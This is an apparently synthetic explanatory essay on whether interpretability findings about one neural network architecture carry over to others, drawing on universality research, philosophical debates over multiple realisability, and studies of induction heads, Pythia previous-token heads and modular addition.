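# Generalising across neural network architectures about shared capabilities

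## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers design the plan for those steps, and training sets the numbers used in them. Networks built to different plans often acquire the same capability, meaning that they can do the same thing on a defined class of tasks, whether or not they work the same way inside. Finding out how a network works inside is slow, so researchers study a few networks closely and hope that the results hold for others.

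Suppose two language models, which are networks that continue a text by predicting what comes next, read a story that introduces Maria Ortega. One is a Transformer, the design behind most language models in use, and the other is a state-space model, a newer design. A page later the text breaks off after "Maria", and both models supply "Ortega". A researcher then examines the Transformer and identifies the parts that look back to the first "Maria" and fetch the word after it. The state-space model has no parts that look back, but it must also have kept the surname and its link to the first name, so some of her description may still apply. The question is how much of it applies, and on what grounds she can say so.

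### Architecture, weights and model instances

A network's architecture is its fixed design, which consists of the kinds of layers it has and how they connect. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside that design. Training starts from random weights and gradually changes them to improve the network's performance on a set of examples, the training data. The measure of performance is called the training objective. For language models, it is usually accuracy in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A random seed is the number that determines the starting weights and often the order of the examples. Two training runs that differ only in seed produce networks with the same architecture but different weights.

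A model instance is a single trained network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines an instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data. The training procedure also belongs in the definition, because Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found that the choice of optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights, affected how cleanly language models encoded numbers. All findings about the insides of networks come from instances, so any claim about transformers in general extends results from the few instances researchers have examined to all the others.

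### Three ways of processing input

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across an image. At each position, a grid of, say, five by five weights computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. The weights are the same at every position, so a grid that responds to a vertical edge will detect one anywhere in the image. Later layers do the same to the outputs of earlier layers, and their units come to respond to larger and more complex patterns.

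A Transformer works by attention. For each token, the layer computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, then averages their values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query better. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) writes the output for token *i* as *oᵢ = Vᵢ · softmax(Kᵢ · qᵢ)*, where *qᵢ* is the query, *Kᵢ* and *Vᵢ* hold the keys and values of tokens 1 to *i*, and softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that sum to one. A small ordinary network then processes each token's vector separately. The whole text stays available for comparison, but the memory this requires grows with the text's length.

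A state-space model reads tokens in order and stores information about past input in a state of fixed size. At each step, an update rule combines the old state with the new token, *sᵢ = u(sᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)*, and the model computes its output from *sᵢ* alone. The model cannot recover anything the state has not retained, so copying from a long text is a natural test of this design. Jelassi and colleagues use the same formula for older recurrent networks, such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM). The best-known recent example is Mamba, which *Mamba* (2023) introduced as an attention-free alternative to the Transformer. Earlier state-space models could not select what to keep based on the input. In Mamba, as *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024) explains, the current token influences the update, so the model can ignore an input or reset the state. Each Mamba layer also contains a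 short convolution, which combines each token with the few before it.

### Four levels of agreement

When both models supply "Ortega", they agree in behaviour on a test. This is the easiest kind of agreement to establish, since we only need to compare their outputs.

Two networks may also agree in their representations. A representation is the vector of internal activity that a network produces for an input at a given layer. Two networks' representations agree if they arrange the same inputs in similar ways, for instance by placing surnames close together and far from verbs.

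A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activity that responds to an identifiable property of the input, such as whether a token is a surname. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation.

Finally, the algorithm is the sequence of steps, described separately from the parts that perform them. In the Maria Ortega example, the algorithm might be to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, then predict what followed it. A mechanism is the internal parts and operations that produce a behaviour, and researchers use the term "induction" for a mechanism that carries out this algorithm. Realisation is the relation between a capability and the mechanism behind it in a given model. One capability may have several realisations.

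Models that behave alike may use different circuits. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined how Transformers with between 1.7 and 9 billion weights compare numbers. In Qwen models, the signal that decided the comparison came from a few attention heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel within a layer. In the other families, the relevant information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. All of these models were Transformers, so circuits can differ even when the broad design is the same. Different models can also share parts of their circuits. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* compared pairs of vision models that give an image the same correct label, such as "rabbit". A few hundred features common to both models were enough to reach 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuits' classification accuracy. The method looks for common features, so it may overstate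 the overlap, but the result is hard to dismiss given how large the overlap is.

Two networks can have similar-looking representations but differ in what they can use. Fu and colleagues trained a Transformer and an LSTM on the same text and examined their vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. In both, the vectors varied in regular cycles with periods of two, five and ten, and the ten-cycle was stronger in the LSTM. They tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 with the Transformer's vectors and stayed at chance with the LSTM's. The LSTM's vectors differed so much among numbers with the same last digit that the groups overlapped, so the cycle didn't help the classifier tell them apart.

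Networks can also carry out the same algorithm with different parts. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, gave small models a stripped-down version of the Maria Ortega problem. The Transformers used attention to link each name to its partner in one layer and to look up the partner in another. Mamba did both in a single layer, using its short convolution for the link and its state for the lookup. Arora and colleagues at first classed this as something other than induction, but after looking inside the layer they called it induction by a different mechanism. Both classifications are defensible, because whether two networks "do the same thing" depends on how coarse a description one accepts.

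### The universality hypothesis

Universality is the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) traces research on it to *Convergent Learning* (2015), by Li, Yosinski and colleagues. Networks with different random starting weights tend to perform about equally well after training, and Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked whether they learn the same features or different ones that work equally well.

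To find out, Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. All four used a slightly modified version of AlexNet, a convolutional network with five convolutional and three further layers, and learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their accuracies fell between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. The researchers recorded the activity of every unit over the whole validation set, the photographs held back for testing, and looked for each unit's most strongly correlated partner in another network. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1, meaning the two units behaved almost identically, and the worst had correlations near 0.3. The average correlation between matched units was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth.

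Part of the mismatch arose because the networks divided the same work differently. One network might use six units to represent the variation in human faces where another uses five, so one unit has no match even though each group as a whole represents the same variation. In the paper's terms, the networks shared low-dimensional subspaces but not the individual basis vectors within them. Other features were rare and appeared in only one network. Since the four networks had the same architecture and data, the experiment shows how much the seed alone can change, but it did not test other architectures.

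Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made the bolder claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Their main examples were curve detectors, units that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle, and high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine texture meets a smooth area and so help to find object boundaries. They showed both kinds in four image networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They also found some low-level features of this kind in networks trained on Places365, a set of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal". All four designs are convolutional and all the training images were photographs, so the networks differed less than one might assume from their names.

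They wrote that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for those features in each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis. In the strong form, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. In the weak form, models share underlying principles, but the features and circuits that implement them are somewhat arbitrary, as if drawn from a common family. They tested both forms on small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. In one such group, the elements are the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two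 reorderings and must name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

Every network examined used the same algorithm, across seven groups and two architectures (a Transformer and a plainer network with one hidden layer), with four seeds each. The algorithm encoded the two elements as matrices, multiplied them, and picked the answer that best fitted the product. But each group has several suitable sets of matrices, and different networks used different sets. Across 50 seeds of the plainer network on the five-object group, the networks varied in which sets they used and how many. The Transformers consistently used fewer sets than the plainer networks, although they had more weights.

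Chughtai and colleagues took this as compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. From such a result, we can predict that a new network trained on the task will probably draw on the known family, but we have to examine the network to find out which members it uses. The evidence against universality in such small networks is disputed. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the best-known apparent counter-example, from networks that learn modular addition, is not a real counter-example.

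The two labels have since shifted in meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) still defines the strong form by features and circuits, and likewise finds evidence only for the weak form. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use weak universality to mean that networks converge on algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, and strong universality to mean that their representations approach one shared form. In a case like the AlexNet experiment, shared subspaces with different units inside them count against the strong form as Chughtai and colleagues define it, but could support it under the newer definition.

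### Why networks might agree

If two networks agree at some level, what we can infer about a third network, whose design nobody has studied, depends on why they agree. If the task has only one good solution, any network that masters the task should reach it. But if both networks just picked up a quirk of the same training text, a third trained on different text may lack it.

If the structure of the task explains why networks share a capability, that would justify the widest generalisation across architectures. In their course notes, *Universality*, Yao and Feucht (2024) outline one argument for this explanation, from Minyoung Huh and colleagues: fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so networks that must do more have fewer suitable representations to learn.

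Shared data can produce agreement between networks even when the networks contribute hardly anything. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number occurs in their training text and found that these counts rise and fall with the same periods of two, five and ten as the number vectors. They then replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. The number vectors of a Transformer trained on the altered text still had these periods, but the last digit could no longer be read from them.

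A shared objective may also be enough to explain a shared capability. Trott points out that induction is obviously useful to any model trained to predict the next token, because text repeats itself. Two language models may both develop induction because they share this objective, and a network with the same architecture but a different objective might never need it.

Networks that share a design can appear similar even before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on centred kernel alignment, a measure from 0 to 1 of how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs overall, while trained models scored 0.612. The random models had learned nothing, so their similarity must come from the Transformer design they shared or from the way the measure works. The paper favours the first explanation, but these two scores alone cannot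 show which is right.

Starting weights are easier to control, and the AlexNet experiment did so by using four random starts. Shared starting weights become a serious concern when developers make several models by training one base model further, since each model may inherit its features from the base model.

Measurement can also suggest agreement where there is none. Olah and colleagues imagine one unit that detects fur and another that detects dog bodies. The two would correlate strongly in ordinary photographs, although they respond to different things. Olah and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to establish first what a feature responds to, and then to show that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours in each model. Most of the evidence for shared representations rests on similarity scores instead, and Barez and colleagues report that recent studies have found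 those results fragile.

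## When a finding about one network supports claims about others

Philosophers argued about this problem long before anyone compared a Transformer with a state-space model, and their usual example was pain. People feel pain and so, apparently, do octopuses, although their brains have little in common. Philosophers still disagree about whether a discovery about pain in people gives psychologists reason to expect the same in octopuses.

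### One kind, many realisations

In the 1950s, some philosophers held that each type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state, as water is identical to H2O. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that if pain is a type of brain state, the same physical-chemical state must occur in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or mollusc, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. He thought this almost certainly false. His alternative is now called multiple realisability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines as the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realise a single mental kind. Memory may be an example. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people have memories because of the hippocampus and bees because of their mushroom bodies, which are very different structures.

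Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from psychology to the other "special sciences", his term for every science except basic physics. His example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. Some monetary exchanges involve strings of wampum, others dollar bills or a signed cheque. A physicist could define "monetary exchange" only by listing such cases, joined by "or". Gresham's law, if true, is about everything on that list, but no law of physics is. Fodor added that the physical differences don't affect whether the law is true or how well the evidence supports it.

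Jerry Fodor concluded that the categories of a special science, such as monetary exchange in economics, can cut across those of physics and still appear in laws. The same might hold for networks. If "can recall a name from earlier in the text" is a category of this kind, there may be laws about every model with that capability, and evidence from Transformers could support them for state-space models too.

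### Jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, granted that mental kinds have many realisations but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. His example was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. If people had examined millions of pieces of jade and found every one green, "Jade is green" would look as secure as any law. But if they then discovered that every piece was jadeite, their records would give no information about nephrite. "Jade is green" combines a claim about jadeite, which would be well supported, with a claim about nephrite, which would be untested.

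The claim about jade lacks projectibility. A property is projectible if observing it in some instances gives reason to expect it in unobserved ones. Some true generalisations lack projectibility altogether. For example, confirming that all the coins in a pocket are copper requires checking every coin, because finding that the first few are copper gives little reason to expect that the next one will be.

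Kim supported the example with a short proof. Suppose that many observed Fs are G, and that this confirms "All Fs are G". Each observed F is also something that is F or H, whatever H may be. If the combined category were projectible, the same observations would confirm "Everything that is F or H is G". That statement entails "All Hs are G", so we would have confirmed a claim about Hs without observing any. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gives a medical version. If ibuprofen helped 50,000 people with arthritis, it helped 50,000 people who have "arthritis or lupus", but nobody has learned anything about lupus from this.

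One objection is that the proof rules out too much, since any category can be split in two. Every emerald is either African or not African, and gemmologists still generalise about emeralds. Kim replied that African emeralds resemble other emeralds in the relevant ways, while jadeite and nephrite do not resemble each other in those ways. Defining a category with "or" is a problem only when it joins unlike things.

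Fodor himself had denied that such combinations make laws. He thought it a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat, but not a law that either sunlight on plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat. Kim used this against him, arguing that if pain always goes together with a list of unlike brain states, and the list cannot appear in a law, then Fodor must explain how pain can.

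Kim thought that pain could not appear in one either. Suppose psychologists confirm that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. On the view that Kim shared with most of his opponents, this is true because of how human brains are wired, so the human evidence gives no reason to expect the same reaction from Martians with different wiring. There would then be separate theories of human, reptilian and Martian pain, and no general theory of pain. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, accepts the same consequence for psychological properties of this sort, writing that human, ape, Martian and robot psychology "are necessarily different sciences".

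Kim also argues from the premise that scientists group things by what they can cause. Each instance of pain can cause exactly what its underlying brain state can, since otherwise some of its causal powers would have no source. So if the brain states differ in their causal powers, the pains do too, and scientists have no reason to group them together.

### The argument applied to networks

Kim was writing about minds, but his argument needs only small changes to apply to capabilities and mechanisms:

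1. What is regularly true of a capability in a given network is true because of the mechanism that produces it there.
2. Networks of different architecture produce the same capability by different kinds of mechanism.
3. Observations of one kind of mechanism give no support to claims about another kind.
4. Therefore, what researchers observe about a capability in one architecture gives no support to claims about that capability in another.

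Suppose the researcher whose two models supply "Ortega" after "Maria" finds that the Transformer makes more mistakes when the story contains two Marias. If Kim's reasoning holds, this finding gives her no reason to expect the same of the state-space model, just as knowing that jadeite is green would give her no reason to expect nephrite to be green.

The claim that capabilities depend on mechanisms is hard to dispute, since everything a trained network outputs follows from its architecture, its weights and the input. The other two premises are more debatable.

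Kim assumed that if two properties always occur together as a matter of natural law, then either both are projectible or neither is. Block objected that this is false if "projectible" has its everyday sense of having good reason to expect something. A person may have good reason to expect pain and no reason to expect a particular brain state, because she does not know that they go together. Block concluded that Kim needs an objective kind of projectibility, in which evidence supports a claim to a certain degree whether or not anyone knows it. The people with the jade records wrongly thought their evidence supported claims about all jade. A researcher who has only compared the outputs of two models could be making the same mistake, and comparing more outputs might not reveal it.

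### When two mechanisms count as different

Lawrence Shapiro has questioned how often multiple realisation happens. His first example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a pair of corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium. They differ physically, but this doesn't affect how they remove corks, so they are not two realisations of a corkscrew in any interesting sense. Two things should count as different realisations only if they differ in the properties that enable them to perform their function.

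Two Transformers trained from different seeds have different weights throughout, but by itself this is like the difference between steel and aluminium versions of the same tool. The networks realise a capability differently only if their weights do the job in different ways. The objection therefore helps the case for generalising, because some apparent differences between networks won't count as differences in realisation.

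Shapiro then posed a dilemma. If two things share the properties that matter for a function, they are the same realisation of it. If they share few or none of these properties, hardly anything interesting will be true of both. Camera eyes and compound eyes both let an animal see, but this is nearly true by definition, and he called such shared laws "numbingly dull".

The dilemma is less clear-cut for networks, because they often overlap only in part. The Transformers and Mamba models that Arora and colleagues studied carried out the same steps using different parts, so a finding about the steps might transfer between them, but a finding about the parts would not.

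Whether two systems count as sharing a state also depends on how finely one describes them. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that philosophers describe mental states coarsely, so that people and octopuses share "pain", but describe brains so finely that no two match. They argued that mental states and brain states match up when both are described at the same level of detail. They pointed to neuroscientists, who successfully study vision in monkeys to learn about vision in people.

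McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, think that artificial networks expose the weakness of this strategy. To say that a network and a person share a brain state, one would have to define brain areas purely by what they do. A "prefrontal cortex" would then be anything that performs executive control, including a piece of software. This makes "brain state" as abstract as "mental state", so the same brain state can have many physical realisations. Similarly, if "induction circuit" means whatever completes repeated sequences, then every model that completes them has one, and saying so adds nothing to the behavioural result.

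Sometimes the match is at a finer level. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice have very different nervous systems, but experimenters have found the same chain of molecular signals at work in all three when short-term memories become long-term ones. The match exists because evolution conserved the molecules across species. For neural networks, shared training text can serve as a similar common inheritance.

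Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, asks how many realisations a function could have. Examples such as corkscrews are misleading because a corkscrew has one simple job, while a brain does many things at once and its handling of information is bound up with its metabolism. The more a function includes, the fewer physical systems could perform it, so Cao thinks Putnam's bet was much riskier than he supposed. Speed is also part of the function, since much behaviour only makes sense at the right time.

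Cao makes an exception for narrow capacities. When an ability is very specific and tested under restrictive conditions, few properties matter, and she is agnostic or even optimistic about finding different realisations. She cites artificial networks that perform limited tasks of vision and hearing as relatively successful examples, though she notes that these tasks seem to strongly constrain which architectures work. She also warns against inferring that problem solving must be multiply realisable because an answer can be either spoken or shown on a screen. This shows only that the output can take many forms, and leaves open whether a different process could have produced it.

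If Cao is right, test scores are a poor basis for generalising. Many different mechanisms could answer the same set of questions correctly, so a score gives little indication of which one a model has. If two models also take similar amounts of time, withstand the same disruptions and make the same mistakes, fewer mechanisms fit, and the models are more likely to share one. However, researchers can compare scores more easily than they can check for these other similarities.

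### Why unlike mechanisms might behave alike

Kim holds that if two architectures use different kinds of mechanism, evidence about one has no bearing on the other. Fodor (1997) rejected this in *Special sciences: Still autonomous after all these years*. He accused Kim of wanting an answer to the impossible question of why there is anything except physics. He held that things of different kinds do in fact fall under common laws, and that nobody should have to explain why before using those laws.

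Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, objects that Fodor wavers between two ideas of what makes the special sciences autonomous. The first is a claim about knowledge, roughly that scientists could not get by with physics alone. The second is that the world contains laws over and above those of physics. A later discussion with the same title attributes to Loewer the conclusion that scientists can have all the explanation and confirmation they need without such extra laws.

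For a researcher comparing two models, the question about knowledge matters most. Fodor's answer doesn't help her much with it, because she already knows that some generalisations hold across different mechanisms. She needs to predict which ones will, and for that she needs a reason why different mechanisms should behave alike.

Block and the philosopher of physics Robert Batterman look for that reason in a common constraint. Block retells Putnam's example of a rigid round peg one inch across, which will not go through a square hole with a one-inch diagonal. This is true whether the peg is metal, wood or glass, although the three have quite different internal structures. Geometry and rigidity explain why the peg won't fit, and anyone who understands this can predict what will happen with a rigid peg made of a new material. In biology, the constraint may come from selection. Unrelated animals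 often develop similar traits because they face similar environments.

For networks, the common constraint can be a shared training objective. If predicting text requires a model to connect a surname with a first name, training will push any network towards some way of doing so, as long as its design allows one. If the researcher is right about what training rewards, she has reason to expect the ability in a third architecture, even without knowing how that architecture would do it.

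Kim would probably call this resemblance superficial. On Block's reading, he regards the likeness between different realisations of pain as no deeper than that between sleeping pills, which all cause sleep. But the peg example suggests that a shared constraint can be the kind of likeness Kim demanded when he defended emeralds. The two minerals that make up jade share no constraint that would make both green. Temperature is more like the peg. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, in a solid something slightly different, and in a plasma something different again, but physicists still have one useful concept of temperature. So the premise that evidence about one mechanism never supports claims about an unlike one is too strong. Such evidence can support them where a common constraint explains the agreement, but only for the properties that the constraint affects.

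A finding may also be useful without counting as evidence. McGrath and Russin accept that multiple realisability means psychological categories are not the same as categories of brain states, but they say it doesn't follow that psychologists can ignore the brain.

They use chess to explain this. People can play it with carved pieces, with coconuts on a beach or on a computer, so a pawn doesn't have to be any particular kind of object. An observer who already knows the rules can ignore what the pieces are made of. An observer who is still working out the rules would benefit from noticing that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, since this suggests that they move in the same way. Coconuts might not offer this clue, but it is still useful where it exists.

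A mechanism found in a Transformer suggests what to look for in a state-space model, even if it gives little reason to believe the same mechanism is there. McGrath and Russin call artificial networks the most plausible candidates so far for alternative realisations of human capacities, but say that proving any particular case will take more work.

### One property at a time

A finding about one architecture usually covers several properties, and each may have a different explanation, so asking whether the finding "generalises" is too blunt.

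Block's discussion of computers shows why we need to know an error's cause to predict where else it will appear. A bug in a program will produce the same error on every machine that runs the program, whatever the hardware. But if the error comes from vibration disturbing the hardware, it can appear on any machine with that hardware, whatever program is running.

Fodor also thought that laws like Gresham's would always have exceptions, and that the physical details would explain them. Each form of money works by its own physical means and can break down in its own way. The ink on a cheque can fade, for instance, which can't happen to strings of wampum. So the law may hold, more or less, across all forms of money, while its exceptions differ from one form to the next.

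For networks, this means that success on a task may generalise across architectures even when failure modes do not. Training rewards success in every architecture, which gives a common reason for it, but does not reward any particular way of failing. Suppose that the state-space model begins to lose track of surnames in very long documents. The likely cause is its fixed-size state, which a Transformer does not have, so the failure is a poor guide to what a Transformer will do, even if the two models do equally well on short stories. But some failures should generalise. If both models get a surname wrong because it hardly ever occurs in their training text, a third model trained on that text will probably get it wrong too.

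In one biological case, the success itself was only partly shared. Experimenters redirected the optic nerves of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see to some extent. Defenders of multiple realisability took this as one function with two realisations. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports, sceptics replied that the ferrets saw much less well than normal ones, and that their hearing cortex had developed some of the anatomy of a visual cortex. Both groups could see, but it would have been a mistake to predict how well one group saw from how well the other did.

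Researchers can also mistake a selection effect for a discovery. All jade has a certain hardness and look because people only call a stone jade if it has them. Similarly, if a team selects only models that pass a test of recalling names, it will find that models of every architecture in the sample can recall names, simply because of how it chose them. Testing whether the models also agree on something that played no part in the selection would be more informative.

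### What counts as the same circuit in two models

Kim considered whether even "human pain" might be too broad a kind, covering several mechanisms, because human brains differ from one another and a single brain changes with age and injury. He replied that neuroscientists have good grounds for thinking that people are alike enough, but he admitted that a science of human psychology is possible only because of this lucky fact. Researchers can't assume the same of networks. In the AlexNet experiment, changing only the random seed left some features with no counterpart in the other network.

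Trott addresses this problem for language models by borrowing a distinction from psychology between research that describes one individual and research that seeks general laws. Most work on the insides of networks seems to aim at general laws, but researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, have studied a sample of one. To generalise from a sample, a statistician would want to know which population it came from and whether it was representative. Nobody has defined the population of language models or said what a representative sample would look like.

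For a long time, psychologists drew conclusions about human thought from studies of English speakers in rich Western countries, but they knew which people they had left out. Sampling language models is harder because the population of possible models includes every combination of architecture, data and starting weights that someone might try. Trott notes that the models available today exist because of particular commercial and research interests. They are not a representative sample of possible models, and a study that included more of them would still have an unrepresentative sample.

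Even with an agreed population, it would still be unclear what "the same circuit" means. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect the first head in the third layer of one model to do the same job as the head with the same number in another. Biologists have a similar difficulty comparing nerve cells across animals, and they deal with it by comparing cells in several respects, such as function, connections and timing. Trott proposes five such axes for circuits. The examples here are about heads that attend to the previous token.

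| Axis | What corresponds in the two models | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job, wherever it is | Both models have heads that attend to the previous token |
| Developmental | The component appears at a similar point in training | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens in both |
| Positional | The component is in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | The heads are about halfway through the layers in both |
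| Relational | The component connects to others in a similar way | The heads supply later heads that carry out induction in both |
| Configurational | The component corresponds to a similar region or shape in the space of weights or activity | The heads' weights occupy the same region in both |

Trott regards functional agreement as the minimum criterion, and probably the only strictly necessary one. Calling two circuits the same becomes more plausible if they also appear at the same point in training and connect to the same kinds of neighbour. Induction heads, a type of attention head, do well by these criteria. Earlier studies found them in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, working with heads that attend to the previous token. Trott thinks it helps that their job is defined over tokens, the units that models process, rather than over a category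 that people brought to the model.

His examples are attention heads, but he says the scheme could cover any component. Researchers can easily ask whether a Mamba model does the same job as a Transformer and whether it learned to do so after a similar amount of text, but connections are harder to compare across architectures. Arora and colleagues' Mamba models did the whole job in one layer, so no earlier layer of heads supplied a later one. The two designs matched on the functional axis but differed on the relational one, which a single verdict of "same" or "different" would not show.

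### Previous-token heads in the Pythia models

Trott applied two of the axes, the developmental and the positional, to what he calls 1-back heads. These are attention heads that make each token attend to the one just before it. They are simple and almost certainly useful for predicting text, so if any component recurs across models, these should.

He used Pythia, a family of English-language Transformers whose developers released models trained from several seeds, with copies from different points in training. He studied 36 networks, nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights). All had learned from the same data, about 300 billion tokens. He examined each network at 16 points in training, most of them within the first 1,000 steps and the last at step 143,000.

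At each point he gave the networks sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For every head *h*, he calculated

*R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ A_h(i, i − 1)*, summing over *i* from 2 to *n*,

where *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence and *A_h(i, i − 1)* is the share of attention that token *i* gives to the token before it. The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it. A head that always attended to the previous token would score 1. To follow a network's development, Trott took the highest score among all its heads at each point.

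In all four sizes, the score rose sharply at around 1,000 steps, when the networks had seen roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on how long a network had trained accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in scores across all 36 networks. The paths of two networks had an average correlation of 0.99 if they were the same size and 0.95 if they were different sizes. However, larger networks developed 1-back heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and their best heads reached higher scores. When two networks differed in size, their paths were more alike if both were large.

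The location of the heads was much less predictable. In the smallest model they tended to appear in the third or fourth layer, depending on the seed. There was little consistency between sizes, apart from some sign of a peak in the middle layers and a tendency for later layers to attend less to the previous token. Trott concludes that the heads are systematic in when they appear but not in where. This is what one would expect if projectibility holds property by property. Someone who knew only the 14-million-weight model could have predicted fairly well when 1-back heads would appear in the 410-million-weight model, but would have had little idea which layers they would appear in.

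The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the paths start low, rise once and then stay fairly high. Any two curves with that shape will correlate strongly, even if one ends up well above the other. The shared time of onset is better evidence, but all four model sizes were trained on the same data for the same number of steps, so the timing could come from the data or the training schedule as easily as from anything about Transformers or language.

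Trott also measured only where the heads attended, and he acknowledges that this doesn't establish their function. A head could attend to the previous token without the rest of the network using what it retrieves. To find out, researchers would have to interfere with the heads and see whether the predictions change.

The main limit on generalising from this experiment across architectures is that all 36 networks are Transformers from one family. In terms of Kim's example, they are all jadeite. The experiment shows that some properties hold steady when seed and size vary, but it doesn't test whether they do when the architecture changes. Trott accepts that the case is narrow and says he chose it because, if researchers could not find regularities among networks this similar, they could hardly hope to find them elsewhere.

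### Objections to looking for general claims

Trott grants that the problem doesn't arise for researchers who only want to understand one model. But he thinks few in the field have such modest aims, and he cites the "periodic table" of features that Olah and colleagues envisaged.

A more serious objection is that automation could make such generalisation unnecessary. If software could quickly find the circuits in any model, researchers could run it on each one instead of guessing about one model from another. Trott replies that a theory of generalisation is a theory of what makes models alike or different, which he considers worth having for its own sake, as a sign that the field understands its subject. He adds that automated tools would produce enormous numbers of separate descriptions, and researchers would need a common vocabulary, such as the five axes, to compare them.

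Both replies show that the theory would still be valuable, but neither quite shows that anyone would need to generalise. A more practical reason to generalise is that software can only examine models that already exist. A developer who is choosing between two architectures, or deciding whether a safety test will still work on next year's design, has to predict something about a network that nobody has trained yet. Researchers also have to ask whether the tools themselves generalise, since a method they validated on Transformers may miss what it should find in a network without attention heads.

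A final problem is that few developers release several seeds of a model or copies saved during training, so researchers can't study most models as Trott studied Pythia. Trott acknowledges this and says that fixing it will probably take coordination between institutions. Meanwhile, he suggests using the few suitable families, such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and focusing each study on the axes that its models allow researchers to compare. For example, they can compare location without copies saved during training.

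Trott hopes eventually for something like a family tree of models that would predict which pairs share a mechanism, and on which axes. Researchers could then tell in advance which models share a capability but not a mechanism, much as jadeite and nephrite are both called jade but are different minerals. Drawing the tree will require experiments that vary the architecture and use a task simple enough for researchers to work out every mechanism in full.

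## Modular addition in small networks

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock face. Three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock, which mathematicians write as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). The number at which the count starts again, here 12, is the modulus. Researchers have trained small networks of several designs on this task, often with a modulus of 59 or 113. The network receives two numbers and must output their modular sum.

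Modular addition is useful because the networks are small enough for researchers to work out their algorithms from the weights. With a modulus of 59 there are only 3,481 possible inputs, so a researcher can run a network on all of them and record what every neuron does. She can write the algorithm as a formula, compare it with the weights, and delete the parts that should be essential if the formula is right to see whether the network fails. This lets her check whether networks share a mechanism, which in larger models she often has to infer from similar outputs or a similarity score.

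### The Clock and the Pizza

A network first looks up a learned vector for each number. In many networks trained on this task, the vectors lie on a circle. On a twelve-hour dial, successive numbers are 30° apart, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Researchers have described two ways of getting from these points to the sum of 8 and 6 on the dial, which is 2.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The sum of 240° and 180° is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. A network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it has to use two identities from trigonometry:

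cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87) and those of 6 are (−1, 0). The identities combine them into (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°. To apply the identities, the network must multiply parts of one input by parts of the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. Neel Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm in a small Transformer.

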